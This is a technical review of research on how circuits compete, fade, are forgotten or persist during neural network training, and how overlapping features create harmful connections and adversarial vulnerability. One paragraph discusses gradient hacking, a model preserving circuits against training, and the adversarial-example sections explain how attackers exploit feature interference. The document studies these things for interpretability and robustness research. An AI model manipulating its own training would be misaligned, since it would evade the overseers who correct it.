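Weight decay appears to be the main reason circles disappear during training. When Ding and colleagues turned it off, all the circles survived, although the networks failed on sums they hadn't seen. Fewer circles survived as they increased it. With their usual setting, the gradient from the loss was close to zero after about 1,000 of the 30,000 steps, and from then on weight decay was the main influence on the circles. In a separate experiment with strong weight decay, He and colleagues found that it pruned the weaker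 frequencies from each neuron after the network had memorized its training data.

A shortage of dimensions can't explain why circles disappear in the 128-dimensional networks, because each circle needs two dimensions and all 29 would fit into 58 without overlap. More circles did survive as the width rose from 16 to 128, as we would expect if they compete for room. But extra width also makes the starting strengths more equal, so fewer circles begin far behind. With random starting points, the strengths vary by about 25% at a width of 16 and 9% at a width of 128. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. The circles could also interfere in the later layers, which had only 100 neurons each.

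The circles that survive training also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, it failed. The loss was still considerable with two circles and almost zero with three. They could describe the circles' growth with linear equations in which some pairs increased each other's growth and others reduced it, but such equations can fit the growth curves well without identifying a cause.

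He et al. did see common examples crowd out rare ones. Their network treats 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 as the same input, so a sum that appears in the training data in both orders counts twice. Early in training, accuracy on these sums rose while accuracy on sums that appeared in only one order fell to zero. The network learned the single-order sums later. This resembles the calculation with a second weight, where training delays the rare circuit but doesn't prevent it from forming.

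### Winning by arriving first

A circuit can also hold another back by doing the same job sooner. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers that complete pairs of tokens, such as "Alan" followed by "Turing". The network can either memorize each token's usual partner or look up what followed the token earlier in the same text, using a mechanism called an induction head. The lookup needs three parts spread over two layers to work together, so the network learns to memorize first.

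From then on, memorizing gets most examples right, and those examples no longer produce a gradient for the lookup circuit. Let r be the fraction of examples with rare tokens that the network cannot memorize, and let v be the fraction of the remaining examples in which the partner is not the usual one. Musat and colleagues proved that, for a large vocabulary and a fully trained memorizing circuit, the lookup circuit's average gradient shrinks by a factor of

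r + (1 − r)v

With r = 0.1 and v = 0.05, this is 0.145, so the lookup circuit receives about a seventh of the gradient it would have had alone. It still emerges, but later. Two circuits can compete like this without sharing any weights, because both reduce the same error. If a circuit rarely reduces the training error further than an easier one already does, both its net benefit and its gradient are small.

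*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) tests a similar race between two small circuits in a network with a learned gate between them. Training turns the gate towards whichever circuit already predicts better, which cuts off the gradient to the other. The researchers slowed the learning of one circuit without changing what the network computes from any given set of weights. This moved the point at which the network switched from one circuit to the other. The lowest possible loss was unchanged, so the difference in outcome must have come from the change in learning speed.

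When competing circuits are equally good, the starting weights can determine which one gets ahead. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) considers several attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, that could all learn the same feature. If the starting weights are small enough, one head is certain to get ahead of the others in learning it, and the random values of those weights determine which one.

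Musat and colleagues found signs of interference between circuits in a three-layer transformer. An induction head needs two layers, so the network could build one from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The researchers varied two of the starting weights and recorded which circuit formed. The two circuits that start in layer 1 share their first step, and the boundary between the starting weights that produced each one was gradual. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses those layers differently from the other two circuits, and its boundaries with both were sharp.

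The circuit with the strongest start did not always win. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a high starting value for a weight in a competing circuit, the one in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that this competing circuit suppresses the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which reduces competition for the circuit in layers 1 and 2. High starting values in a circuit's own weights could not produce that pattern, so the circuits must affect one another.

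Even this experiment varied the starting weights, not the degree of conflict. To measure how often interference changes which circuit wins, researchers would need to vary the overlap between two circuits while holding their frequency, starting strength and weight decay fixed. Ding and colleagues came close by changing the width of a network, but this also alters the starting strengths.

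## What happens to a circuit when the data stop rewarding it

In a fixed mix of data, even a rarely used circuit receives some gradient. If the examples that need it disappear, the loss no longer preserves it. The network can then lose the circuit because updates for other tasks change the weights it depends on, weight decay shrinks them, or the randomness of training moves them.

### When new training leaves a circuit alone

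Consider one layer of a circuit, which multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W. For a new example with input x′, gradient descent changes W by −ηδx′ᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the error signal at the layer's output. The layer's output for the old input x therefore changes by

−ηδ(x′·x)

If x′ is perpendicular to x, a gradient step on x′ doesn't change Wx, however large the error on x′. If every new input is perpendicular to x, Wx stays the same throughout training, provided there is no weight decay. In a circuit with several layers, the inputs have to be perpendicular at every layer. A bias acts like an input that always equals 1, so the biases must not change either.

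Superposition makes this condition hard to meet. Suppose the features for French and chess are neighbouring directions in a pentagon, with an overlap of 0.309, and one readout uses both. If training on data that contain chess but no French raises the readout's response to chess by 1, its response to French also rises by 0.309.

Spare capacity helps a network keep its old circuits while it learns from new data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small English language models on Spanish while penalizing changes to their predictions on text the models had generated themselves. A model that had seen 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but a model of the same size that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Among models with the same initial loss, larger ones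 forgot less. The penalty is a form of replay, which means training on old examples, or substitutes for them, alongside the new ones. Replay restores some of the reward for the old circuits, but it can't add capacity to a full network.

### How weight decay fades a circuit

Let s be the strength of a circuit that depends on a single weight and works best at s = 1. Let w be its training pressure, meaning its frequency times its importance. With a weight-decay penalty of size λ, the loss is

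½w(1 − s)² + ½λs²

and gradient descent changes the strength at a rate of

ds/dt = w(1 − s) − λs

The two terms cancel at

s = w/(w + λ)

With λ = 0.01, a circuit with a pressure of 1 keeps 99% of its full strength, one with a pressure of 0.01 keeps half, and one with a pressure of 0.001 keeps 9%. Once the data stop rewarding the circuit, w is 0 and only the decay term remains, so

s(t) = s(0)e^(−λt)

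Once the data stop rewarding a circuit, each update multiplies its strength by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, trained one of their image networks with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, which gives an unrewarded weight a half-life of about 69,000 steps. They also proved that after a classifier's training on new classes has converged, the part of an old class's average representation that lies outside the directions used by the new classes shrinks by the same factor at each step, or stays fixed if λ is 0. The proof assumes that the representations of each new class's examples have collapsed to nearly a single point.

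A circuit that runs through two layers is more fragile. If its strength is the product of two weights, both decay, so it fades twice as fast. Even when the data reward it with pressure w, its strength settles at 1 − λ/w, and it disappears if w is λ or less. When λ and w are both 0.01, the single-weight circuit keeps half its strength, while the two-layer circuit keeps none.

How fast an unused weight shrinks also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. If the decay term is part of the gradient that Adam rescales, an otherwise unused weight shrinks by roughly the learning rate η per step, almost regardless of the decay strength λ. At η = 0.001, a weight of 0.5 would shrink to about zero within about 500 steps once the old gradients had faded from Adam's running averages. *Grokking Can Be Steered*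 (2026) reports that, under this version of Adam, each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay shaped the final circuit, and that scaling both terms together did not change the circuit or its 92 nearly unused neurons.

### Random drift

Gradient descent usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the weights keep fluctuating after the average gradient has reached zero. Training corrects the fluctuations that raise the loss, while those that leave it unchanged add up to a random walk.

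*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) studied this drift in networks that had already learned their task. Their performance held steady while their internal representations slowly rotated. Task-irrelevant inputs made the rotation faster. In a simple autoencoder, halving the learning rate cut the drift rate to an eighth, and doubling the variance of weak irrelevant inputs quadrupled it.

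Training still pushed the layers of those networks to stay consistent with one another. An unrewarded circuit gets no such correction, so random changes to its weights can gradually ruin it. But a weight that receives no gradient from any example receives no gradient noise either, so a circuit perpendicular to all new inputs is safe from this kind of drift too. Drift probably changes other circuits more slowly than a consistent pull from a new task would. Random steps of 0.0001 typically add up to 0.1 after a million updates, whereas steps of that size in one direction reach 0.1 after a thousand.

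The noise can also pull a neuron's weights to zero, as Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stochastic Collapse*. Near zero, the noise is proportional to the weights, so it acts like multiplying them by a random factor at each step. Multiplying by 1.1 and then by 0.9 gives 0.99, so equal increases and decreases shrink a weight. A high learning rate or a small batch strengthens the effect, which can remove a neuron even when keeping it would lower the loss slightly.

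### Tracking strength and overlap across tasks

Two papers from 2026 examine how overlap between features affects forgetting. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) created synthetic data whose true features never change. In two of their set-ups, a fixed random network turned 50 feature values into a signal of 2,000 numbers, and a fixed rule assigned each input to one of 25 classes. The trained network had to compress the signal into nine or five dimensions and predict the class.

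Because the features are known, the researchers could switch on one feature by itself at any point in training and record the vector that the network produced. They tracked two numbers for each feature:

- its strength R, which is the length of its vector;
- its overlap S, which is the sum of the squares of the other features' components along its direction.

The tasks came one after another, each with its own features, and every update mixed new examples with a few stored examples from earlier tasks. The researchers then fitted an equation for R's rate of change as a function of R, S and the time since the feature first appeared.

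Overlap between features grew as tasks accumulated, dipping briefly at the start of each new task. Rarer features overlapped more, but this didn't always lead to forgetting. In the fitted equation, features that were both weak and heavily overlapped lost strength fastest. For strong features, overlap made little difference and sometimes went with slight growth. Features were most vulnerable soon after they appeared.

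The fit is less reliable than the raw measurements because it uses polynomial terms up to degree 10 and its coefficients varied between runs, although the signs of the main effects were stable. Because of the replay, old features never lost their reward completely, so the experiment shows which features fade when their reward is reduced, but not what happens when it ends.

### What a new task does to features it doesn't need

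*Putting a Face to Forgetting* describes forgetting as a change in feature directions. A direction can rotate towards others or shrink, and both reduce the feature's capacity. Wasilewski and colleagues' measures give the same quantity, because capacity as Scherlis and colleagues define it equals

R²/(R² + S)

A weak feature that overlaps heavily with others therefore has little capacity. In the pentagon, halving the length of one feature's direction while leaving the others unchanged reduces that feature's capacity from 0.4 to 0.14.

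The paper's theorem shows when a new task changes a feature direction. Let φᵢ be the direction of feature i and fᵢ its value. The new task has a readout v, which produces the output ŷ = Σⱼ(v·φⱼ)fⱼ, and its target is y. With squared error, the average update is

Δφᵢ = −η E[(ŷ − y)fᵢ] v

where E is the average over the new task's data. This follows from differentiating ½(ŷ − y)² with respect to φᵢ. The direction can move only along v, and only if the error tends to vary with the feature's value.

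If the feature never appears in the new data, fᵢ is always 0 and its direction doesn't move. If the feature appears but is irrelevant to the new target, any readout response to it is an error, and training removes the part of the direction that causes the response. Suppose a direction of length 1 has a component of 0.5 along a fixed readout of length 1, and the feature appears on its own. Training removes that component and leaves a length of 0.87. With three such mutually perpendicular readouts, the remaining length is 0.5, and with four it is zero.

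The experiments used 80 features, 20 dimensions and five tasks, with five readouts per task. Forgetting was low when each task had its own features and much higher when all the features stayed active. More readouts worsened the loss of capacity, which is consistent with the theorem.

Depth also made forgetting worse. When the researchers added linear layers before the feature directions, performance on old tasks fell even if those tasks shared no features with the new ones. This probably explains an apparent conflict between the two papers. Under the theorem, training preserves features that are absent from the new data, but the theorem assumes each direction is a separate set of weights. Wasilewski and colleagues' features all passed through the same encoder weights, so training on one set of features could change the directions of another.

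The papers also differ in what they count as retention. Wasilewski and colleagues count a feature that grows stronger as well retained. In the deeper networks of *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, features of old tasks grew stronger but performance still fell, apparently because readouts calibrated to the earlier, weaker signals gave the wrong values.

A small vision transformer showed a mixture of these effects. It learned to classify ten kinds of images in five tasks, each with two classes and its own output layer. The researchers tracked its features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that finds one set of features across several versions of a model. Most features that were important for the old tasks remained active but faded, while overlap changed little. Training used no weight decay, so the updates for new tasks must have caused the fading. When all the tasks shared one output layer,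 overlap was a bigger problem. These results come from one small model, and the crosscoder only approximates its features.

### Erased or misread

A circuit can give the wrong answer even though the information it needs is still in the activations. Later layers may have changed, or the signal may have moved to where they no longer read it correctly. Output accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases from one where the information has been erased.

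One test is to freeze the network and fit a new linear readout to its activations on old examples. If the new readout works, the information has survived. The toy networks in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* show how far the two measures can differ. The table gives the fraction of their original performance that these networks lost on old tasks.

| How the new task used the old features | Lost with the old readout | Lost with a new readout |
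|---|---|---|
| All of them, in the same way | 21% | almost none |
| Half of them, with no consistent role | 26% | 12% |
| All of them, in the opposite way | 33% | 16% |

In the last row, the features' strength and capacity had increased, but training had rearranged their directions, so interference that used to cancel no longer did. A readout may therefore be unable to recover a particular combination of features even when they have ample capacity.

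Lanzillotta and colleagues applied the same test to image classifiers. Storing a small number of old examples for replay was enough to keep the old classes distinguishable in the activations, but keeping the output layer accurate took far more examples. A successful new readout doesn't prove that a whole circuit survived, since a readout can recover many properties even from random layers.

Brief retraining can also test whether a model has lost what it learned. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. Retraining at that point restored nearly all of it, and retraining at the end of the new task still restored 96%. A model that had lost the tested facts would have scored close to zero after retraining, so the facts were still stored in the model when its accuracy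 collapsed.

The most direct evidence comes from undoing the suspected change. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small transformer facts about invented people, then trained it on new people whose answers came from a different set. Recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered without replay, and later declined slowly.

The formula for the change in an old output explains the collapse. Questions such as "The hometown of … is" have similar inputs whoever they are about, so each update for a new person also changes the activations for the old people. The parts specific to each new person mostly cancel, but the common part adds up and pushes every old fact towards the new set of answers. Because the old facts all move together, the differences between them remain.

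The transformer also rescales its activations to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the differences between facts. This eventually hinders the new facts too, and training reverses the shift. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from the outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They attribute that decline to fact-specific changes that gradually erase each fact.

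They then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. They removed the largest direction from the change that new training had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. When the new facts were about invented people, recall also partly recovered on its own. It never did so when the new facts were about real products, perhaps because the kind of product gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. The edit still restored most of the old facts in that case. A circuit can therefore seem lost for as long as training continues, even though most of its information is intact.

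### When another circuit takes over the reward

Training can also stop rewarding a circuit while the data stay the same, if another circuit starts to perform the same task. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image to label. The network first learned to find the matching image and copy its label. Much later, it switched to remembering which label belonged to each kind of image and looking for that label in the input.

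To find out what had changed, the researchers combined weights from different points in training. Using the final layer 2 weights at every point reproduced nearly the whole history of the network's behaviour. Freezing layer 1 stopped the behaviour from changing. The original circuit had therefore lost only its first half, and the new strategy reused the rest.

When the data stop rewarding a circuit, weight decay can protect it by suppressing the circuit that competes with it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that the copying ability faded less when weight decay acted on layers outside the attention heads, where the network could store memorized labels. It also faded more slowly in wider models, as we would expect if the two circuits compete for capacity. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers the more general explanation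 that weight decay favours circuits that produce large outputs from small weights. A general rule needs no extra weights for each new example, so with enough data it can produce the same outputs with smaller weights than memorization can.

### Circuits that never lowered the loss

A circuit that was never useful may increase the loss or have no effect on it. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that gradient descent removes any circuit that increases the loss, because it adjusts every weight according to its current local effect, regardless of any past usefulness. But where the loss is already minimal, the average gradient is zero, and *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) shows that gradient noise and the biases it creates then govern how the weights move. The two positions mostly concern different circuits, since only a harmful circuit produces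 a gradient against itself. Conjecture also accepts that a harmful circuit could last through a whole training run where the loss is very flat.

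## Harmful connections that training leaves in place

Training can remove harmful circuits but leave harmful connections in place, because a network has far more connections between features than it has weights. Many of these connections are by-products of weights learned for other reasons, and gradient descent can't remove one connection without changing others.

### Why shared dimensions create unwanted connections

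Suppose the features for French and chess have neighbouring directions in a pentagon, with an overlap of 0.309, and a circuit uses the French direction to make French words more likely. If French is connected to these words with a strength of 1, chess is connected to them with a strength of 0.309. Nothing in the data links chess to French words, so this connection exists only because the two features share dimensions.

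The strength of such a connection is a virtual weight. If wⱼ is the direction of feature j and vᵢ is the readout direction of a feature i in a later layer, the virtual weight from j to i is

Uᵢⱼ = vᵢ·wⱼ

which is also the factor that multiplies feature j's value in the cross-talk formula. With n features in each layer there are n² virtual weights, but the network stores only the 2nm numbers that make up the directions. At most m rows of the table U can therefore be linearly independent, so the network can't set every entry freely.

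For example, a network might have to copy n = 100 features through m = 20 dimensions. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to the other 99. If each feature's direction has length 1 and is also used to read that feature out, the squares of the 9,900 unwanted weights add up to at least n(n − m)/m = 400, so their root-mean-square size is at least 0.2.

When features share dimensions, the weights between them must overlap too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this weight superposition. Some of the resulting virtual weights are interference weights, which either have no effect on the loss or increase it.

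Sharing a weight doesn't always cause interference. Suppose the features for French (f₁) and chess (f₂) have opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and two circuits each have to double one of them. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, because 2h = 2f₁ − 2f₂. Circuits that apply the same operation to their inputs can therefore share weights without adding interference. When the features' directions overlap only partly, the circuits share their weights only partly.

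### Two definitions of interference weights

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is roughly the value it would have if training could adjust every virtual weight separately. The second sets a single virtual weight to zero and measures the change in the loss. The weight is real if the loss rises, and it is an interference weight if the loss falls or hardly changes.

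The two definitions can give different results. If the ideal weight from French to French words is 1 but the network has 0.7, the missing 0.3 is interference under the first definition. Under the second, the whole 0.7 weight is real because removing it would raise the loss.

The two definitions also differ on helpful overlap. In Prieto and colleagues' word-reconstruction network, "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". A network with a separate dimension for every word wouldn't need that help, so the ideal weight from "December" to "Christmas" would be about zero. The connection is therefore interference under the first definition but real under the second.

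The second definition fits the cost-benefit hypothesis better, since both concern effects on the loss. But testing one weight at a time can make unwanted weights look useful, because if two of them cancel each other, removing either one raises the loss. Neither definition is practical for large models. Two layers with ten million features each would have 100 trillion virtual weights between them to optimize or test.

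### What two training runs agree on

To study interference weights in a simple case, Olah and colleagues reinterpreted the storage model as a set of circuits that each copy one feature. They used 100 features and 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. They stopped training early because the weights at that point looked more like those of a real language model.

Two such networks were trained from different random seeds, and each virtual weight in one was plotted against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights matched perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still didn't match.

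We should expect this if the task determines the useful connections but the arrangement of the feature directions depends partly on chance. Finding the same connection in different runs is therefore good evidence that it is real. Its absence from some runs is weaker evidence that it is useless, since the starting weights can also determine which useful circuits a network keeps, as they did for the circles in modular addition.

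In the copying task, the size of a weight was enough to separate the two kinds. Olah and colleagues therefore designed a harder task with 128 features and 16 dimensions. The target was

y = ReLU(Ax − 0.1)

where A is a table of connections. They divided the features into eight blocks of 16 and allowed connections only within a block, each with a probability of 0.1 and a strength between 0 and 1. On average, about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections are then real.

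In the trained networks, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues had trouble finding a task that produced this overlap, and they never found one in which both the overlap and the variety between runs lasted until training converged. They describe their results as preliminary.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, reproduced the harder task and tested how much the interference weights increase the loss. Their method ranks the virtual weights by learning a score for each one. At every step it keeps a different number of top-ranked weights, suppresses the rest, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Using the final ranking to filter the virtual weights gave a lower loss than the trained network had, so the omitted weights together had been increasing the loss.

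Ordinary training couldn't simply copy this filter, because the network can't switch off individual virtual weights. Unlike the original, the replication by Arora and colleagues also fixed the input directions at random values, because this matched the published behaviour most reliably. Training therefore couldn't rearrange those directions to reduce the harm, and interference might do less harm in a network that learns them.

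### A small transformer with 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million weights, which they trained on ordinary text and code. To make its computation easier to read, they replaced its neurons with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to produce the same output from 4,096 rarely active features.

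They then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores, including those that run through the four attention heads. There were about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of stored weights. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, this expanded version gives exactly the same outputs as the original transformer.

The researchers measured two properties of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when the weight is set to zero, so it is negative for a harmful weight.

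The transformer computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to one of these scores, the effectiveness is

½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. This approximates how far the output probabilities would move without the weight.

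A large virtual weight can therefore be very ineffective. Suppose the source is a token that is present, so s is 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 20,000 times as high.

### How the model tolerates a bad connection

The useless connection from "IN" to "utions" is an example. It is the largest direct virtual weight from "IN", but it is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights. The weight to "T" ranks first by effectiveness, and the weight to "E", which the model needs to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, ranks second.

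The transformer adds together the scores from its three main paths. When it completes ACETYLCHOLINE, the direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the path through the neurons to "ATION". But each path also gives the correct token, "E", a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total. An error in one path does little damage if the other paths don't make the same error.

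Another example is a feature that responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest virtual weights lead to tokens in Arabic script, and these connections are ineffective or harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some of the most harmful weights remain among helpful ones.

Large weights can also cancel each other out. The largest positive weights into a feature that detects line breaks in code come from positions in the text. Position information reaches the feature both directly and through attention, but the two contributions almost cancel, adding little more than a constant. Anyone who looked only at the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the feature responds to position.

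### Many harmful weights, but little total harm

The researchers measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen virtual weights on a billion tokens of text. On average, 47.6% of them helped, about 13% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful. But the total help was about 13 times the total harm, because the harmful weights had much smaller effects.

A second sample of 1,111 weights covered the range of effectiveness more evenly. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Each of the six types of connection had at least one helpful weight that was ten or more times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss.

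To see how many weights the model needs, the researchers removed the least effective ones first and measured the loss on new text in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

These increases are small compared with what the model had learned. Its loss was 3.38, while giving every token the same probability would result in a loss of 8.32. Removing 70% of the virtual weights therefore undid about 0.2% of the improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones worked much worse.

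Unlike Arora and colleagues' learned ranking, effectiveness doesn't distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones. Pruning by effectiveness therefore shows how many weights the model can do without, but not how much removing the harmful ones would improve it.

The pruned model is still far too dense for anyone to read its circuits directly. Removing 85% of the virtual weights leaves about 50 million. Keeping only 1%, roughly the number of weights in the original transformer, makes performance much worse. The random sample suggests that more than 150 million of the virtual weights are helpful.

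Most virtual weights contribute very little to the total helpfulness. About 2.4% of them, or eight million, account for 90% of it, but reaching 99% takes 13.6%, or 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of units is a bigger obstacle than the ranking method. For example, the model may follow a simple rule about languages or parts of speech, but when the units are individual tokens, that rule appears as thousands of separate weights. Other researchers avoid some of this problem by training networks with few nonzero weights from the start.

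The transformer's loss was also still falling when training ended, so more training might have reduced some of the harmful connections. Training used no weight decay either, which might have shrunk weights that contributed nothing. The results show that harmful connections can remain in a trained language model, but the proportions come from one very small model.

### Why training leaves them in place

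Training can be slow to correct a harmful weight that leads directly to a token's output score. When the weight's source is present and the token isn't the correct next one, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight is p, the probability that the model gives the token. Other paths that keep p low therefore also weaken the correction.

Suppose the weight from "IN" to "utions" is 2 and the model gives "utions" a probability of 0.0001. The weight adds about 0.00009 nats to the loss each time "IN" appears. If a weight of 2 instead helps the correct token reach a probability of 0.3, it lowers the loss by about 1.7 nats, which offsets about 20,000 of those small increases.

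Training corrects a connection in proportion to its effect on the model's output over the training data, which depends on how often its source feature is active and how much the connection changes the output when it is. A large connection can persist if the features involved rarely matter at the same time.

Shared weights can preserve a harmful connection even after training has converged. If we count only the direct path from "IN" to the 4,096 output scores and hold the output directions fixed, all 4,096 virtual weights depend on the 256 numbers that represent "IN". At a minimum of the loss, the gradient for each of those 256 numbers is zero, but each gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients for all 4,096 virtual weights. The terms in that sum can cancel without any of them being zero, so a harmful weight can remain because lowering it would change other weights and raise the loss by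 at least as much as it reduced it.

Harmful connections therefore don't refute the cost-benefit hypothesis, as long as the hypothesis applies to circuits and the weights they share rather than to individual virtual weights. A harmful connection can be part of the interference that a useful circuit causes. So a strong connection in a trained network is not evidence that the connection lowers the loss.

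In another toy model, the data determine which connections training corrects. Olah and colleagues used two groups of 100 features, and every input contained features from only one group. The virtual weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. The ReLU removes this negative cross-talk, as it does for opposite pairs. These weights would do harm if features from both groups appeared together, which never happened in training.

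### Inputs that exploit interference

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make the network produce a mistake. An attacker can exploit interference by changing many features at once, choosing the direction of each change so that interference that would normally cancel adds up.

If an attacker can change the input to a linear readout by a vector of length ε, the most they can change a feature's reading is ε times the length of that feature's row of virtual weights. Without superposition, the row contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the reading changes by at most ε. If 100 features of length 1 share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, each row has a length of √(100/20), or about 2.2, so the same attack can change the reading more than twice as much.

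"Toy Models of Superposition", which introduced the storage model in 2022, reports a similar pattern in trained networks. Vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The attacks changed each input by at most a tenth of the average input's length.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment with a more standard attack that follows the gradient of the loss. They trained 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and made the features rarer from one network to the next. Vulnerability again increased with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Making features rarer also changes the inputs under attack, but they argue that this should make the networks look less vulnerable.

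In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether interference predicts which changes an attacker will make. Each class in their task had its own inputs, and the correct class was the one whose inputs had the largest sum. Because they knew this rule, they could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the correct answer.

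Let wᵢ be the direction for class i. To push the network from class a to class b, the best attack changes the inputs for class i in proportion to

wᵢ·(w_b − w_a)

The attack changes the inputs for classes a and b. If the directions overlap instead of being perpendicular, it also changes inputs for other classes.

Five classes numbered around a pentagon illustrate the difference. Suppose all the evidence is for class 1, and an attacker wants the network to choose class 2. The table shows the smallest change that ties the two classes.

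| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence after | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Network's score before | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Network's score after | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.25 | −0.81 | −0.25 |

A slightly larger change makes the network choose class 2, although class 1 still has by far the most evidence. The biggest changes are to classes 3 and 5, which seem to have nothing to do with the attacker's goal. If the directions were perpendicular, the attacker would have to give class 2 as much evidence as class 1 has, which would change the correct answer.

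In the trained networks, a standard attack algorithm found changes close to the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In another test, the researchers kept one class perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes did not affect its inputs.

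Overlap can also explain why the same attack often works on different networks. The formula depends only on the dot products between directions, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attacks, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different seeds arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

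### How much interference explains in image classifiers

Deep image classifiers are harder to test because most of their features are unknown. Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, whose final layer has a known direction for each class. They added a narrow layer just before that layer and tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how attacks affected classes other than the original and the target.

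For ten kinds of images, the correlation between predicted and measured effects fell from 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions to 0.16 when it had ten. For 100 kinds of images, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100 dimensions.

Overlap can also matter without an added narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in an ordinary vision transformer from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in its activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

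Attacks still succeeded when the correlations were low, so interference between class directions can't be the main explanation in every network. The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Its image experiments cover only the final layer, although vulnerability could arise from unknown features in earlier layers.

Gorton and Lewis compared earlier layers in ordinary versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, with those in versions trained to resist attacks. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the resistant versions' activations more accurately with the same number of active features, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But this measure is indirect, because activations that vary in fewer ways may be easier to reconstruct regardless of how much the feature directions overlap.

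Gorton and Lewis also measured how attacks changed the activations. At the last stage of ResNet18, a strong attack increased the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351, as we would expect if it exploited many small overlaps. A weaker, one-step attack increased the number only to 128. They could not directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so they don't know how much of its vulnerability comes from interference.

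None of these experiments tested whether an attacker could use connections such as the one from "IN" to "utions" to manipulate a language model. Olah and colleagues think researchers may be able to ignore interference weights when studying what a model has learned to do, but they aren't fully convinced. Ignoring these weights could be a mistake, most obviously when the model receives unusual inputs.

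### Features lost in training against attacks

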